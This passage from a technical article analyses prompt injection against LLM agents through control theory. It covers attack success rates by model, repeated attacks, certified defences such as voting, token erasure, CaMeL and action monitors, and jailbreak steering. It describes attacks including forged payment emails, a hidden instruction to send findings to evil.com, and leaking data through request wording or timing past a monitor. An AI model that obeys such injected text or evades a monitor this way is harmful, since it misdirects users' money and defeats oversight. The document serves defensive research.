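| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
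| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 7.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 15.2% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 16.4% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 17.8% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 27.1% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

For every model, one attempt at a nearby incorrect answer worked more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal. Meta-SecAlign's training against prompt injection seems to have taught it to reject unrelated goals more than incorrect answers. Agents showed the same pattern. In AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, three attempts at an incorrect action succeeded in 7.5% of cases for Claude Opus 5, 10.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks with unrelated goals succeeded in 1.5% to 2.3% of cases.

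The agent comparison slightly favours the nearby goals, because a matching tool call counted as success for them, whereas success on the unrelated goals required a change in the simulated environment. Human reviewers also found that, in a sample, about 9% of the incorrect answers and 13% of the harmful ones did not meet the benchmark's criteria. Neither problem is large enough to explain a rise from 0.4% to 33%. Gong and colleagues caution that they changed the attacker's goal as well as the wording, so the results do not show that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by staying close to the task.

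These attacks cause little drift by most measures other than harm, which is a problem for an ISS bound. Reducing the gain mainly rules out large departures from the task, which current models already resist fairly well. The small, plausible changes that remain can do just as much harm.

### Repeated attempts

Developers now publish success rates for repeated attacks, often using tests by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and an article by The Decoder on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 give more recent figures.

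| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | – | 2.0% after 15 |
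| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | – | 27.0% after 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | – | 8.5% after 15 |

The sets of attacks may differ between developers and over time, so it is safest to compare models from the same report. These comparisons show rapid progress. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own automated test, up from 96.23%. Anthropic calls its later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

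Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the trials were independent, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In NTBench, attacks meant to make the same model give an incorrect answer succeeded in 19.2% of tasks, given three attempts per task. A low success rate for one collection of attacks is therefore weak evidence about attacks with other goals.

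If all scenarios were equally difficult and attempts were independent, an attack success rate of 4.7% on one attempt would become 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were only 34% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and remain unbroken after the easier ones have failed. Suppose an attack works with probability 0.5 in one scenario, 0.1 in a second and 0.01 in a third. On average, 42% of the scenarios remain unbroken after ten attempts, 12% after 100 and about 0.001% after 1,000.

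*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tried many variations of the same harmful request and found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, so later attempts helped less and less. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that such a power law breaks down for a finite set of requests once the hardest request dominates the average. The share of requests not yet broken then falls exponentially, as in the three-scenario example. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore overestimate how many attempts it takes to break the last scenarios.

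A bound based on the largest disturbance does not depend on how often that disturbance is repeated. Suppose the email assistant receives one hostile 60-token email per turn, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a wrong payment. The chance of at least one wrong payment is 63% after 1,000 emails and 99% after 5,000, but the largest disturbance is still 60 tokens. If drift is the probability that a wrong payment has happened so far, γ(60) therefore has to be 1, even if the chance per email is only one in a billion.

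Two other bounds are possible. If drift is the chance of a wrong payment on the current turn, γ(60) can be 0.001, but the bound then doesn't limit the total loss. Adding up the disturbances limits the probability of any wrong payment to at most 0.001 times the number of hostile emails. The attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. If a single email fooled assistants 0.21% of the time, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra failed in OpenAI's test, sending it once to each of a million assistants would fool about 2,100.

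### Certificates that count documents

The experiments give little reason to expect a small gain from the language model itself, but software can create one by limiting each document's influence on the result. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. It gives the model one passage at a time, collects a separate answer for each, and combines the answers by a fixed rule. A corrupted passage can completely control the answer generated from it, but it cannot affect how the model reads the other passages.

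Suppose the assistant wants a supplier's account number and retrieves ten emails. Seven separate answers give account A, one gives account B because of a typing error, and two give no number. The software chooses the account with the most votes. If an attacker can replace k of the ten emails, the worst case is to replace emails that supported A with ones that support B:

A has at least 7 − k votes, and B has at most 1 + k.

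With k = 2, A still wins 5 to 3, but with k = 3 the vote ties 4 to 4 and the guarantee no longer holds. If the attacker can only add emails, A keeps its seven votes and still wins with up to five additions.

This certificate holds for hostile text of any wording and length, and it needs no Lipschitz constant for the model. It gives an informative gain, which edit distance and token counts did not. One or two corrupted emails cause no drift, while three or more might misdirect the whole payment. The certificates for embeddings also guarantee an unchanged output for perturbations up to a fixed size, but they cover only slight shifts of existing words.

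Free-text answers need a more elaborate rule, because two passages can support the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear in enough of them, and asks the model to write a final answer from the remaining keywords. Computing the certificate then requires checking every set of keywords that could remain after an attack.

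The other version averages the next-token probabilities from the separate passages at each step as the model writes. With ten passages, each corrupted one can lower the leading token's average by at most 0.1 and raise a rival's by at most 0.1. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.2, two corrupted passages can reduce the lead of 0.5 by at most 0.4, so the leading token stays ahead, but with three it might not. When the lead is too small, the software uses the token the model would choose without any passages. A long answer is certified only if the attacker cannot change any of its tokens.

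The guarantee has several drawbacks. The model has to run ten times instead of once. Voting also cannot combine facts from different passages, so it would fail if one email contained an invoice amount and another contained the account to use. Most importantly, voting requires redundancy. If only one genuine email mentions the supplier's account, a single forgery produces a tie.

The margin that blocks a forgery also makes the assistant keep paying the old account after the supplier changes banks, until most of the retrieved emails give the new one. An attacker who can send three emails as easily as one also gains more by sending three. The software could count each authenticated sender only once, but the certificate would then depend on the authentication.

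### Certificates that erase tokens

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts adversarial tokens instead of documents. It protects a filter that recognises harmful text. An attacker may try to get harmful text past the filter by adding a few tokens, so the method also runs the filter on versions of the text with up to d tokens erased. It rejects the text if the filter flags any version.

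Suppose the filter recognises a hostile instruction, and an attacker adds 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. One of the shortened versions omits exactly those 20 tokens, leaving the original instruction, which the filter flags. If the plain filter catches a text, the protected filter is guaranteed to catch it with up to d added tokens, whichever tokens the attacker chooses.

The number of versions to check depends on where the additions can be. If they are all at the end, d = 20 requires 21 checks. If they can be anywhere in a text of 100 tokens, even d = 3 requires 166,751. Each check can also raise a false alarm. With an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, 21 checks would reject about 2% of harmless texts, and 166,751 would reject practically all of them. Real checks on overlapping texts are not independent, so the increase should be smaller, but more checks would still reject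 more harmless texts.

The certificate covers only texts that contain something the filter can detect. A forged notice with a new account number may contain no suspicious instruction, and erasing tokens from it then doesn't help the filter detect the forgery. The nearby goals in NTBench pose the same difficulty, since a filter can't detect a slightly wrong answer without having the correct one. Voting can handle some of these cases because it compares the claim with other documents.

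### Repetition under a certificate

Repeated attacks are less of a problem for a voting certificate than for a low attack success rate. Suppose the margin at every step is large enough to withstand two corrupted emails, no step involves more than two, and the software fixes all random choices in advance. Then the first answer is the same as in the clean run, so the agent takes the same action and receives the same results, apart from any new hostile emails. The same argument applies at each later step. Even a thousand steps of attack cause no drift, so the largest disturbance at a single step is the right measure here.

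The count must include everything the attacker has written that the agent can still read. If the software saves hostile emails and retrieves them, an attacker who sends one email per day exceeds the limit of two on the third day.

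## Can the software around the model supply the bound?

RobustRAG's voting certificate holds even if an attacker completely controls some of the model's answers. A developer can extend this reasoning to a whole agent by assuming the attacker controls the model and proving a bound for the software around it.

Let x(t) be the state of whatever the agent acts on, a(t) the action that the model picks, and w(t) a disturbance from some other source:

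x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t)).

The software accepts only actions from a fixed list. Suppose that one Lyapunov function V satisfies

V(f(x, a, w)) ≤ λ V(x) + σ(|w|) for every action a on the list,

with λ below 1. The ISS bound then holds whatever the model picks and whatever it has read. Injected text does not appear in the inequality because it can only change the choice of a, and the inequality already covers every choice.

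For example, suppose the state is a single number, each action multiplies it by 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, and the disturbance adds at most d per step. A model that always picks 0.5 keeps the state within 2d of zero in the long run. A hijacked model that always picks 0.9 lets it reach 10d, so hijacking raises the bound by at most a factor of five. If a developer adds an action that multiplies the state by 1.05, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the model would never choose that action in ordinary use.

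### A defence agent with a fixed list of actions

*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) proved ISS for an agent of this kind. The agent configures endpoint detection and response software, which watches an organisation's computers for intruders. The model works through deterministic tools. One computes the best move in a game where one side commits first and the other responds, and another updates estimates of what the intruder is doing. Others analyse an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take through the network. The model must choose from a finite catalogue of actions, which the software around the model enforces where the tools return their output.

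The disturbance is the behaviour of an intelligent adversary in the network. The proof uses a composite Lyapunov function, which combines several quantities into one number. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, accepted the proof without gaps. Two corollaries extend the certificate to any controller and any adversary that choose from their catalogues. Prinos and colleagues also found that their claims held with a margin on 282 attack graphs from real enterprises.

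No term in this theorem measures hostile text, but the corollary about controllers still covers some prompt injections. If an intruder plants an instruction in a file name or log entry that the agent reads, and the instruction takes over the model, the model becomes a different controller choosing from the same catalogue, and the bound still holds. The bound fails if the intruder can get an action outside the catalogue past the software, or can use a technique missing from the adversary's catalogue. Falsified sensor data are a separate danger, because the tools would compute from wrong numbers even if nobody had hijacked the model.

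In the experiments, outcomes within the bound depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the intruder's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a fixed greedy rule, and the result was identical in all 40 runs across four temperatures. Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on worse strategies in another 40 runs but never went outside the catalogue. The 59% reduction is specific to Sonnet 4, and a hijacked model could lose all of it. The only remaining guarantee would be the certificate, which has to allow for the worst choice in the catalogue at every step.

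### What a gate lets through

A composite function V can fall while one of its parts gets worse. If V is the sum of two risks, an action that lowers one by 3 and raises the other by 2 still lowers V by 1. *SiLR* (2026) measured this effect in gates, programs that check an agent's action before it takes effect. The test enumerated 42,410 physically unsafe actions in states of a simulated electricity grid that had both voltage problems and overloaded lines. A gate that judged each action by one aggregate score admitted 17,200 of them (40.6%), while a gate that compared every constraint separately admitted none. A proof that V stays small is therefore safest to rely on when the largest value it allows would be harmless even if it came entirely from one part.

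*SiLR* also tested its gate against prompt injection. The injected message impersonated the grid's operator and demanded an aggressive fixed setting. The gate's rejection rate rose sharply, which suggests that the model often followed the message and the gate blocked the resulting actions. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* tested its gate without an LLM, using a scripted planner instead. In 2,250 simulated runs across several configurations, injected commands succeeded 64% of the time against an unguarded agent and never succeeded against one with the full gate.

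A strict gate can also stop useful work. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports 18 trials of defence agents that could request only actions declared in advance, in a fixed format. In 13 trials, the agent blocked the right connection and contained the attack. In four, its output failed the format check, and in one it made a valid decision to do nothing. An attacker who cannot make such an agent do harm may still be able to make it produce output that the software rejects. A stability certificate covers this case only if the list of actions includes inaction.

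### Limiting how often the agent changes course

It is not enough for every action on the list to be safe when used alone. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the model can choose between two rules:

Rule 1: p becomes 0.5p + 2q, and q becomes 0.5q.

Rule 2: p becomes 0.5p, and q becomes 0.5q + 2p.

Applying either rule repeatedly brings both numbers to zero. But if p starts at 0 and q at 1, and the model alternates between the rules, q is 4.25 after two steps and about 19 after four. A hijacked model could make this system diverge using only approved actions. No single Lyapunov function decreases under both rules, so the argument for a fixed list doesn't apply. The software can restore stability by making the model keep each rule for at least five steps, because five or more steps under either rule always bring the state closer to zero.

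Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, turn this into a general condition in continuous time. Their agent can adjust the parameters of a controller, switch to another controller, wait for slow tools, rearrange its own workflow and revise its goals. Each of these freedoms uses up part of a shared stability budget. Let r be the rate at which the Lyapunov function falls while the agent changes nothing. The system is stable if

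r > Lρ + Mη + bτ + (ln ν)/T + (ln μ)/S.

Here ρ is the fastest rate at which parameters may change, η is the fastest rate for goals and other design choices, and τ is the total delay. T is the average time between switches of controller, and S is the average time between rearrangements of the workflow. L, M and b measure how sensitive the Lyapunov function is to each continuous change, while ν and μ are the largest factors by which it can jump at a switch or a rearrangement.

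Their worked example has r = 0.609, L = 0.8, b = 2.5 and ν = 2.2, with fixed goals and one term for all switches. If parameters adapt at a rate of 0.15, the delay is 0.03 seconds and the agent switches every 4 seconds, the remaining margin is

0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = +0.217,

and the simulated system settled. With an adaptation rate of 3.5, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a switch every 0.4 seconds, the margin is −4.662, and the system diverged.

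Software can enforce such a budget without understanding the model. In the stable example, adaptation and delay leave 0.414 for switching, so the condition holds if the agent switches at most once every 1.9 seconds on average. A timer can block requests to switch sooner, even if a hostile document causes the model to make them. The software can also cap the size of each parameter change and stop waiting for slow tools. The sensitivities L and b would still have to be estimated, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such assumptions may be difficult to verify when an LLM makes the decisions.

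The numbers illustrate the budget but do not certify the simulated system. Eslami and Yu took r from one controller's equations, leaving out the delayed feedback that the simulation contains. With that feedback included and the delay set to zero, the slowest part of the state decays at a rate of about 0.10. A Lyapunov function that grows with the square of the distance, as the theorem requires, then has a guaranteed decay rate of at most about 0.20. The three terms in the stable example's budget add up to 0.392, so the theorem's condition is not met. The simulation could still settle because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

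The theorem does not cover prompt injection. Eslami and Yu write a message from a person or another agent as its intended content plus an ambiguity term. An injection would have to enter through a term like that, but they set it to zero. The theorem shows that an undisturbed system returns to rest, so it does not itself give a gain, and the simulations contain no language model.

### Treating the model's errors as a disturbance

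The alternative is to keep the model inside the proof and assume something about its errors. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which an LLM supervises a fast conventional controller, for instance by setting its targets every few seconds or minutes. They write the model's output as

θ = θ\* + δ,

where θ\* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. They assume that large errors are rare, so that the probability of |δ| exceeding ε is at most some p(ε). If the controller's output changes by at most K times the error, and the fast loop is ISS, the state should stay within a distance that depends on the error. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and they identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

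The template is better suited to accidental mistakes than to attacks. If a model makes a serious mistake on one input in a thousand, an attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it every time.

Clipping the output replaces the probability with a fixed limit. Suppose a model sets the target temperature of a building, the ideal target is 20 degrees, and the software accepts only targets from 18 to 24. The error cannot exceed 4 degrees, even if an attacker writes every word the model reads. If the heating controller has a gain of 1, the building ends up within 4 degrees of the ideal, apart from the effects of weather and other disturbances, so the attacker can make it waste energy but cannot make the pipes freeze.

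This works because a stable controller sits between the model and the building. Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast loop. If an LLM writes control code that engineers verify before use, all the classical guarantees apply. If it adjusts the settings of a running controller, the inner loop can keep its stability. If it issues the actions itself, almost no formal guarantee remains. The email assistant issues its own actions, and it has no controller beneath it to reverse a misdirected payment.

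### Components that feed each other

A bound for the software and a bound for the model do not automatically give a bound for the two together, because the agent's actions change what it reads next. The small-gain condition, which goes back to a theorem by the control engineer George Zames in 1966, says when they do. Let A be the largest deviation of the assistant from its clean run, B the largest deviation of its surroundings, and d the direct effect of the injection. Suppose that

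A ≤ 0.5 B + d and B ≤ 1.5 A.

Substituting the bound on B into the bound on A gives A ≤ 0.75A + d, so A ≤ 4d and B ≤ 6d. Each trip around the loop returns at most 75% of the deviation, so the total stays finite. This holds even when the surroundings amplify deviations, as they do here, if the assistant reduces them enough.

If the assistant's gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the product is 1.2 and the same substitution gives A ≤ 1.2 A + d. This holds for every A, so it doesn't bound A. The system may still be stable, because the gains are upper bounds and the real responses may be smaller or partly cancel.

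For gains that are not proportional, the condition is γ₁(γ₂(r)) < r for every positive r. This is hard to satisfy with text. If changes are counted in whole documents, the condition at r = 1 requires that changing one document lead to no changed documents after one trip around the loop. An assistant fails this test if one changed email can change an action and the changed action always produces a changed email in reply. A voting rule could pass it, because one corrupted document would then change nothing. The software can also cut the loop by not returning the results of an action to the model. One gain is then zero, so the condition holds whatever the size of the other.

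Groups of agents contain many such loops. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe them with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists use for the way people's opinions change in discussion. Each agent holds an opinion b, which is a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. After every round it becomes

b(t+1) = g s + (1 − g) [k b(t) + (1 − k) × the weighted average of its neighbours' opinions],

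where s is the agent's initial belief, g is its stubbornness, and k is the weight it gives to its current opinion.

If every honest agent has some stubbornness, this rule is a contraction. When the attacker behaves the same way in two runs, the distance between the runs is multiplied by at most 1 − g each round, so the group is input-to-state stable with the attacker's opinion as the input. If the honest agents have no stubbornness, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it to that opinion. The gain from its opinion to theirs is then 1, the largest possible.

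Between these extremes, the attacker's influence depends on which agents listen to which. Suppose a group of ten agents includes one attacker that never changes its opinion, and the nine honest agents have g = 0.2 and k = 0.5 and weight their neighbours equally. By the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, the attacker's opinion makes up 70% of the group's final average if all communication runs through the attacker, 26% if every agent communicates with every other, and 18% if the attacker is one of nine agents that report to an honest coordinator. As the group grows, the last two shares fall towards zero, but the share of an attacker at the centre falls only to about 67%.

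The developer chooses these connections, so here too the software can lower the gain. Abedini and colleagues propose giving less weight to agents that appear untrustworthy during the discussion. Making the agents more stubborn would also help, but it would make agreement harder to reach.

They report that the model closely matches the behaviour of several families of LLMs, and that groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. A good fit to observed discussions does not bound the effect of the most persuasive message an attacker could write. The threat model also excludes messages that rewrite another agent's instructions. A prompt injection could create the stubborn agent, but if it then spread by taking over that agent's neighbours, it would change their stubbornness too. The formulas assume that stubbornness is fixed.

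### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) sets one gain to zero by design. The first of its two models receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The second extracts values from emails and web pages, and cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that origin against a policy before each tool call.

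For the invoices, the program might find this week's emails, extract an amount and an account number from each, and pay them. Write the program as P(r), a function of the user's request r alone. If two runs have the same request and different mail, then

distance between the two programs = 0,

however long or clever the injected text is. Strictly speaking, a gain function has to increase, so zero is not itself a valid gain. But every gain function, however small, is a correct bound on a distance that is always zero. The bound also holds at the smallest sizes, unlike the gains that allow one token or one document to change everything.

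The zero applies only to the program. The stranger's account number can still pass through it as data, because the program pays whatever account the second model extracts. An attacker can also influence the program's conditions. If it pays only when an email confirms delivery, a forged confirmation can trigger the payment. With three such yes-or-no conditions, an attacker can choose among up to eight sequences of actions, all already in the program. Hostile text can also reach the user, who may act on a false summary.

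The policy on origins can close the data channel, for example by allowing payments only to accounts that the user has typed or confirmed. That would block a payment to the forged account number, but also one to the genuine new account of a supplier that had changed banks. The software has to keep the record of origins when the agent saves text to long-term memory, or a stored injection could return later as trusted text.

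Another design lets the model plan freely and checks each action as it leaves the agent. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies this design to agents that test computer systems for weaknesses with the owner's permission. In the paper's example, the client allows the agent to make up to 10,000 read-only web requests to the client's own domain and to send reports only to the operator's dashboard. A page on the client's site contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to evil.com. A monitor denies any such request, whatever the model decides, because evil.com is out of scope.

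Every sequence of actions that passes the monitor provably satisfies the contract, for any agent, including a hijacked one. The core of the proof was checked in Lean. The proof bounds rule violations but not distance from the clean run, so the hijacked agent could still use all 10,000 requests on useless pages. A spending limit in such a contract would reduce the email assistant's worst-case loss from the whole £10,000 in the account to whatever total the contract allowed.

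The guarantee holds only if every action reaches the monitor before it happens and the monitor describes it correctly. Lean can check the argument that follows from this assumption, but not whether a real system meets it. A tool that bypasses the monitor voids the guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover the content of permitted messages or the timing of actions. If an attacker controls the site under test, the agent could reveal its findings through the wording of a permitted request to that site, or through the pauses between requests.

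### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

The main objection to these designs is that they restrict how the agent can use what it reads, which is a problem for context-dependent tasks such as paying the invoices. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot support such tasks. Their benchmark, AgentPI, contains five types of context-dependent task, each with a matching attack.

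| What the user asks for | What the attack changes | Effect on a program fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Call a named tool | Which tool the agent calls | The program already names the tool |
| Use a value from a document | The value | The false value passes through as data |
| Act only if a condition holds | The apparent facts | The text chooses the branch |
| Calculate something, such as the lowest price | The calculation or its inputs | The wrong result passes through as data |
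| Follow the instructions in a file | The instructions | Nobody can write the program before reading the file |

The last column applies CaMeL's approach to the five types. Wang and colleagues tested eight other defences, but not CaMeL, on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, and Melon, which checks whether an action follows from the user's task, stopped nearly all attacks that switched tools or abused delegated instructions. Neither helped much against changed values, false conditions or corrupted calculations. In those attacks, the agent calls a permitted tool for a permitted purpose, so checking the action does not reveal the attack.

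Where the defences worked, it was partly because the agent did not act. Attacks that switched tools succeeded least often against Progent, but the agent using it completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. That agent also ran about 20% faster than the undefended one, because it often stopped early. With Task Shield, which has another LLM check each step, runs took about three times as long as with no defence. A newer model would probably complete more tasks and resist more attacks, but it would still have difficulty with changed values, because a forged notice of new bank details can read exactly like a genuine one.

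Software that cannot recognise the forgery can still limit what it costs. Suppose the second model reads each email separately, and the interpreter records which email every account number came from. For any one email, the software pays at most £50 in total to accounts that the email introduced, until the user confirms them. It refuses to pay an account with no recorded origin. The attacker's account number can then enter only through the attacker's own emails, so

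money sent to the attacker ≤ £50 × number of forged emails.

This is an informative gain, which the language model alone could not provide. One forged email costs at most £50 and ten cost at most £500, whatever they contain and however the model processes them. The count has to include every forged email so far, because the losses add up. An attacker who sends 200 emails could still empty a £10,000 account unless the software also limits the total.

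Under this bound, a supplier who really has changed banks receives only £50 and must then wait for the user. A limit of £1,000 per email would let the assistant pay most small invoices from such suppliers without the user, but an attacker could then take everything with ten forged emails.

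## Would a bound on rule violations, or on their probability, be easier to prove?

The limit of £50 per forged email bounds a loss without reference to the clean run, which may be the wrong standard anyway. Suppose the assistant reports "Your invoices are paid" in one run and "I have paid your invoices" in the other. Measured as text, that is more drift than one wrong digit in an account number. The clean run can also contain mistakes, and staying close to it preserves them.

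*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept a class of outcomes instead of a single text or sequence of tool calls. The class can include abstaining or passing the task to a person, so an assistant that stops to ask about a suspicious email can still meet its contract.

Software such as the monitor for security-testing agents can rule out some violations whatever the model does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that a contract holds at every instant, under a coverage assumption about every state that execution can reach, including through outside interactions. Restricting the agent's access makes that assumption easier to establish. If outside events can push a system over a limit before any software reacts, one can at best bound how far over it goes.

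### Input-to-state safety

Describe the safe states by a function h that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For a heated building whose pipes must not freeze, h could be the temperature minus 5 degrees. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, call a system input-to-state safe if, from every safe starting state,

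distance from x(t) to the safe set ≤ ρ(largest |w(s)| with s ≤ t),

where w is the disturbance and ρ is a gain function. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) credits the notion to Romdlony and Jayawardhana, who built on Sontag's work, and notes that Krstic and Bement had pursued similar ideas earlier.

The distance to the safe set is zero everywhere inside it, so two runs can differ by any amount there without affecting the bound. The system x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) + u(t) fails incremental ISS because one push can move it permanently from 0.96 to −0.96. But tanh always lies between −1 and 1. If all states in that range are safe, a disturbance of at most d takes the system at most d outside it, so the system is input-to-state safe with ρ(r) = r. An agent with several stable ways of behaving could likewise satisfy a safety bound, provided all of them are acceptable.

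Proofs use a barrier function, which plays the part of the Lyapunov function. In continuous time, it is enough that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − σ(|w|),

where α and σ are increasing and zero at zero, and α is negative for negative h. Without a disturbance, h may fall while it is positive, but it may not fall at the boundary, and it has to rise when it is negative. A disturbance relaxes this requirement. If α(h) = ah and the disturbance never exceeds d, h can fall only until the two terms cancel, so

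h ≥ −σ(d)/a.

With a = 0.5 and σ(r) = r, the bound allows a violation of up to 0.2 for a disturbance of 0.1, and up to 2 for a disturbance of 1.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) gives a way to build a controller with this property. Suppose the control u and the disturbance w both act on h through the same factor g, which may depend on the state:

dh/dt = f + g(u + w).

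Suppose also that a control k would keep the system safe if w were zero, so that f + gk ≥ −ah. The method uses u = k + g instead. This adds g² + gw to the right-hand side, which is at least −w²/4 for any g, so the violation is at most d²/(4a). The argument works because g multiplies both the disturbance and the control, so the extra control has a strong effect wherever the disturbance does. If the disturbance affected h through a different factor, its effect could be strong where the control's is weak.

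For text, this definition has the same loophole as ISS, because a gain that permits the worst violation in response to a single token is valid for every agent. The bound −σ(d)/a is also useless when losses add up. For example, if h is a budget minus all the money misdirected so far, nothing brings h back up, so a is zero.

Safety has an advantage when an agent and its surroundings affect each other. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, 2026) proves a small-gain theorem whose condition applies only to negative values of the safety functions, which represent violations. Parts of a system may react strongly to one another while all of them are safe, as long as violations shrink each time around a feedback loop. The theorem allows an assistant to have long exchanges with a supplier, which a small-gain condition on all deviations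 might rule out.

### A safety margin for text generation

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies barriers to a simplified transformer. It treats the transformer as a system that changes continuously from the first layer to the last, so time represents depth within a single pass. A classifier gives the last token's vector a toxicity score, and h is the permitted maximum minus that score. The filter adjusts the first token's vector, which affects the last token through attention.

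An earlier filter of this kind kept h from becoming negative but let it come arbitrarily close to zero. Singh and colleagues add a margin ε by means of the barrier Lyapunov function

V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. Whenever h is below a chosen target level, the filter drives V down towards its value at the target. They prove that h then never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. The starting state must lie above the margin and must not be approaching it too fast. The proof also covers only a region of states in which the control can influence the score.

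The filter tolerates some disturbance. With the settings in the paper's simulation, h stays above the margin if the disturbance never exceeds

δ\* = r/L,

where r is the fastest recovery that the filter demands between the margin and the target, and L is the largest factor by which the control channel can amplify an error. The starting value of h must also be high enough for the size of the disturbance. For a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3, r works out at about 0.12. The disturbance budget is then 0.12 if L is 1, and 0.012 if L is 10.

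This result assumes that the disturbance enters only through the control channel, for example as an error in the adjustment to the first token. A hostile email instead adds its own tokens, and attention carries their influence directly to the last token. The email also changes the starting state, and the guarantee does not apply to a prompt that starts inside the margin. Even without these problems, the theorem would cover only one pass through the layers, not the many turns of an agent's task.

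The simulation used two tokens moving on a circle. Without disturbances, none of 150 runs crossed the safety boundary with either filter, and the median closest approach was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the old one. With adversarial disturbances of up to 0.10 in the control channel, the tokens crossed the boundary in 18% of 40 trials with the new filter, compared with 55% with the old one, and they breached the new filter's own margin in 42%. They also breached that margin in 1.3% of the undisturbed runs. Singh and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the simulation updated the control at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes that it adjusts continuously.

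The experiment defined toxicity with a fixed formula, so it could not show whether a learned boundary holds under attack. Many real classifiers are not smooth enough for the method, so the filter would need a smooth copy. If the copy's score is always within η of the original's, a margin of ε on the copy leaves a margin of ε − η on the original. But η must bound the error on every input, including any an attacker finds. With a margin of 0.1, a single text on which the copy is wrong by 0.2 voids the guarantee.

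### Steering hidden states away from harmful text

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested learned boundaries on real models. Its method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks to separate the hidden states of harmful responses from those of harmless ones. While the model writes, software checks the hidden state at each token and, if the networks classify it as unsafe, shifts it just enough to satisfy a barrier condition.

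On Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, 22.8% of responses to a set of risky prompts were harmful. Steering with a barrier trained on one category of harm reduced this to 4.7% on average, and combining barriers for all 14 categories reduced it to 0.9%. The team then tried ten jailbreak attacks. Nine were fixed methods that had also supplied the training data, though with different harmful requests. The tenth was adaptive and searched for prompts that worked against the model with its defence switched on. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

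| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Fixed attacks, steered | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

The learned boundary held well on Llama and poorly on Gemma. The 53% for Gemma is the best result from seven steering strengths; the other six gave 64% to 73%. Since a much stronger correction did not help, the boundary is probably in the wrong place, letting the attack reach hidden states that the networks classify as safe but that still lead to harmful text. On Qwen, stronger steering did reduce the adaptive attack's success to 1.3%, but the model then refused 70% of harmless test prompts, up from 28%.

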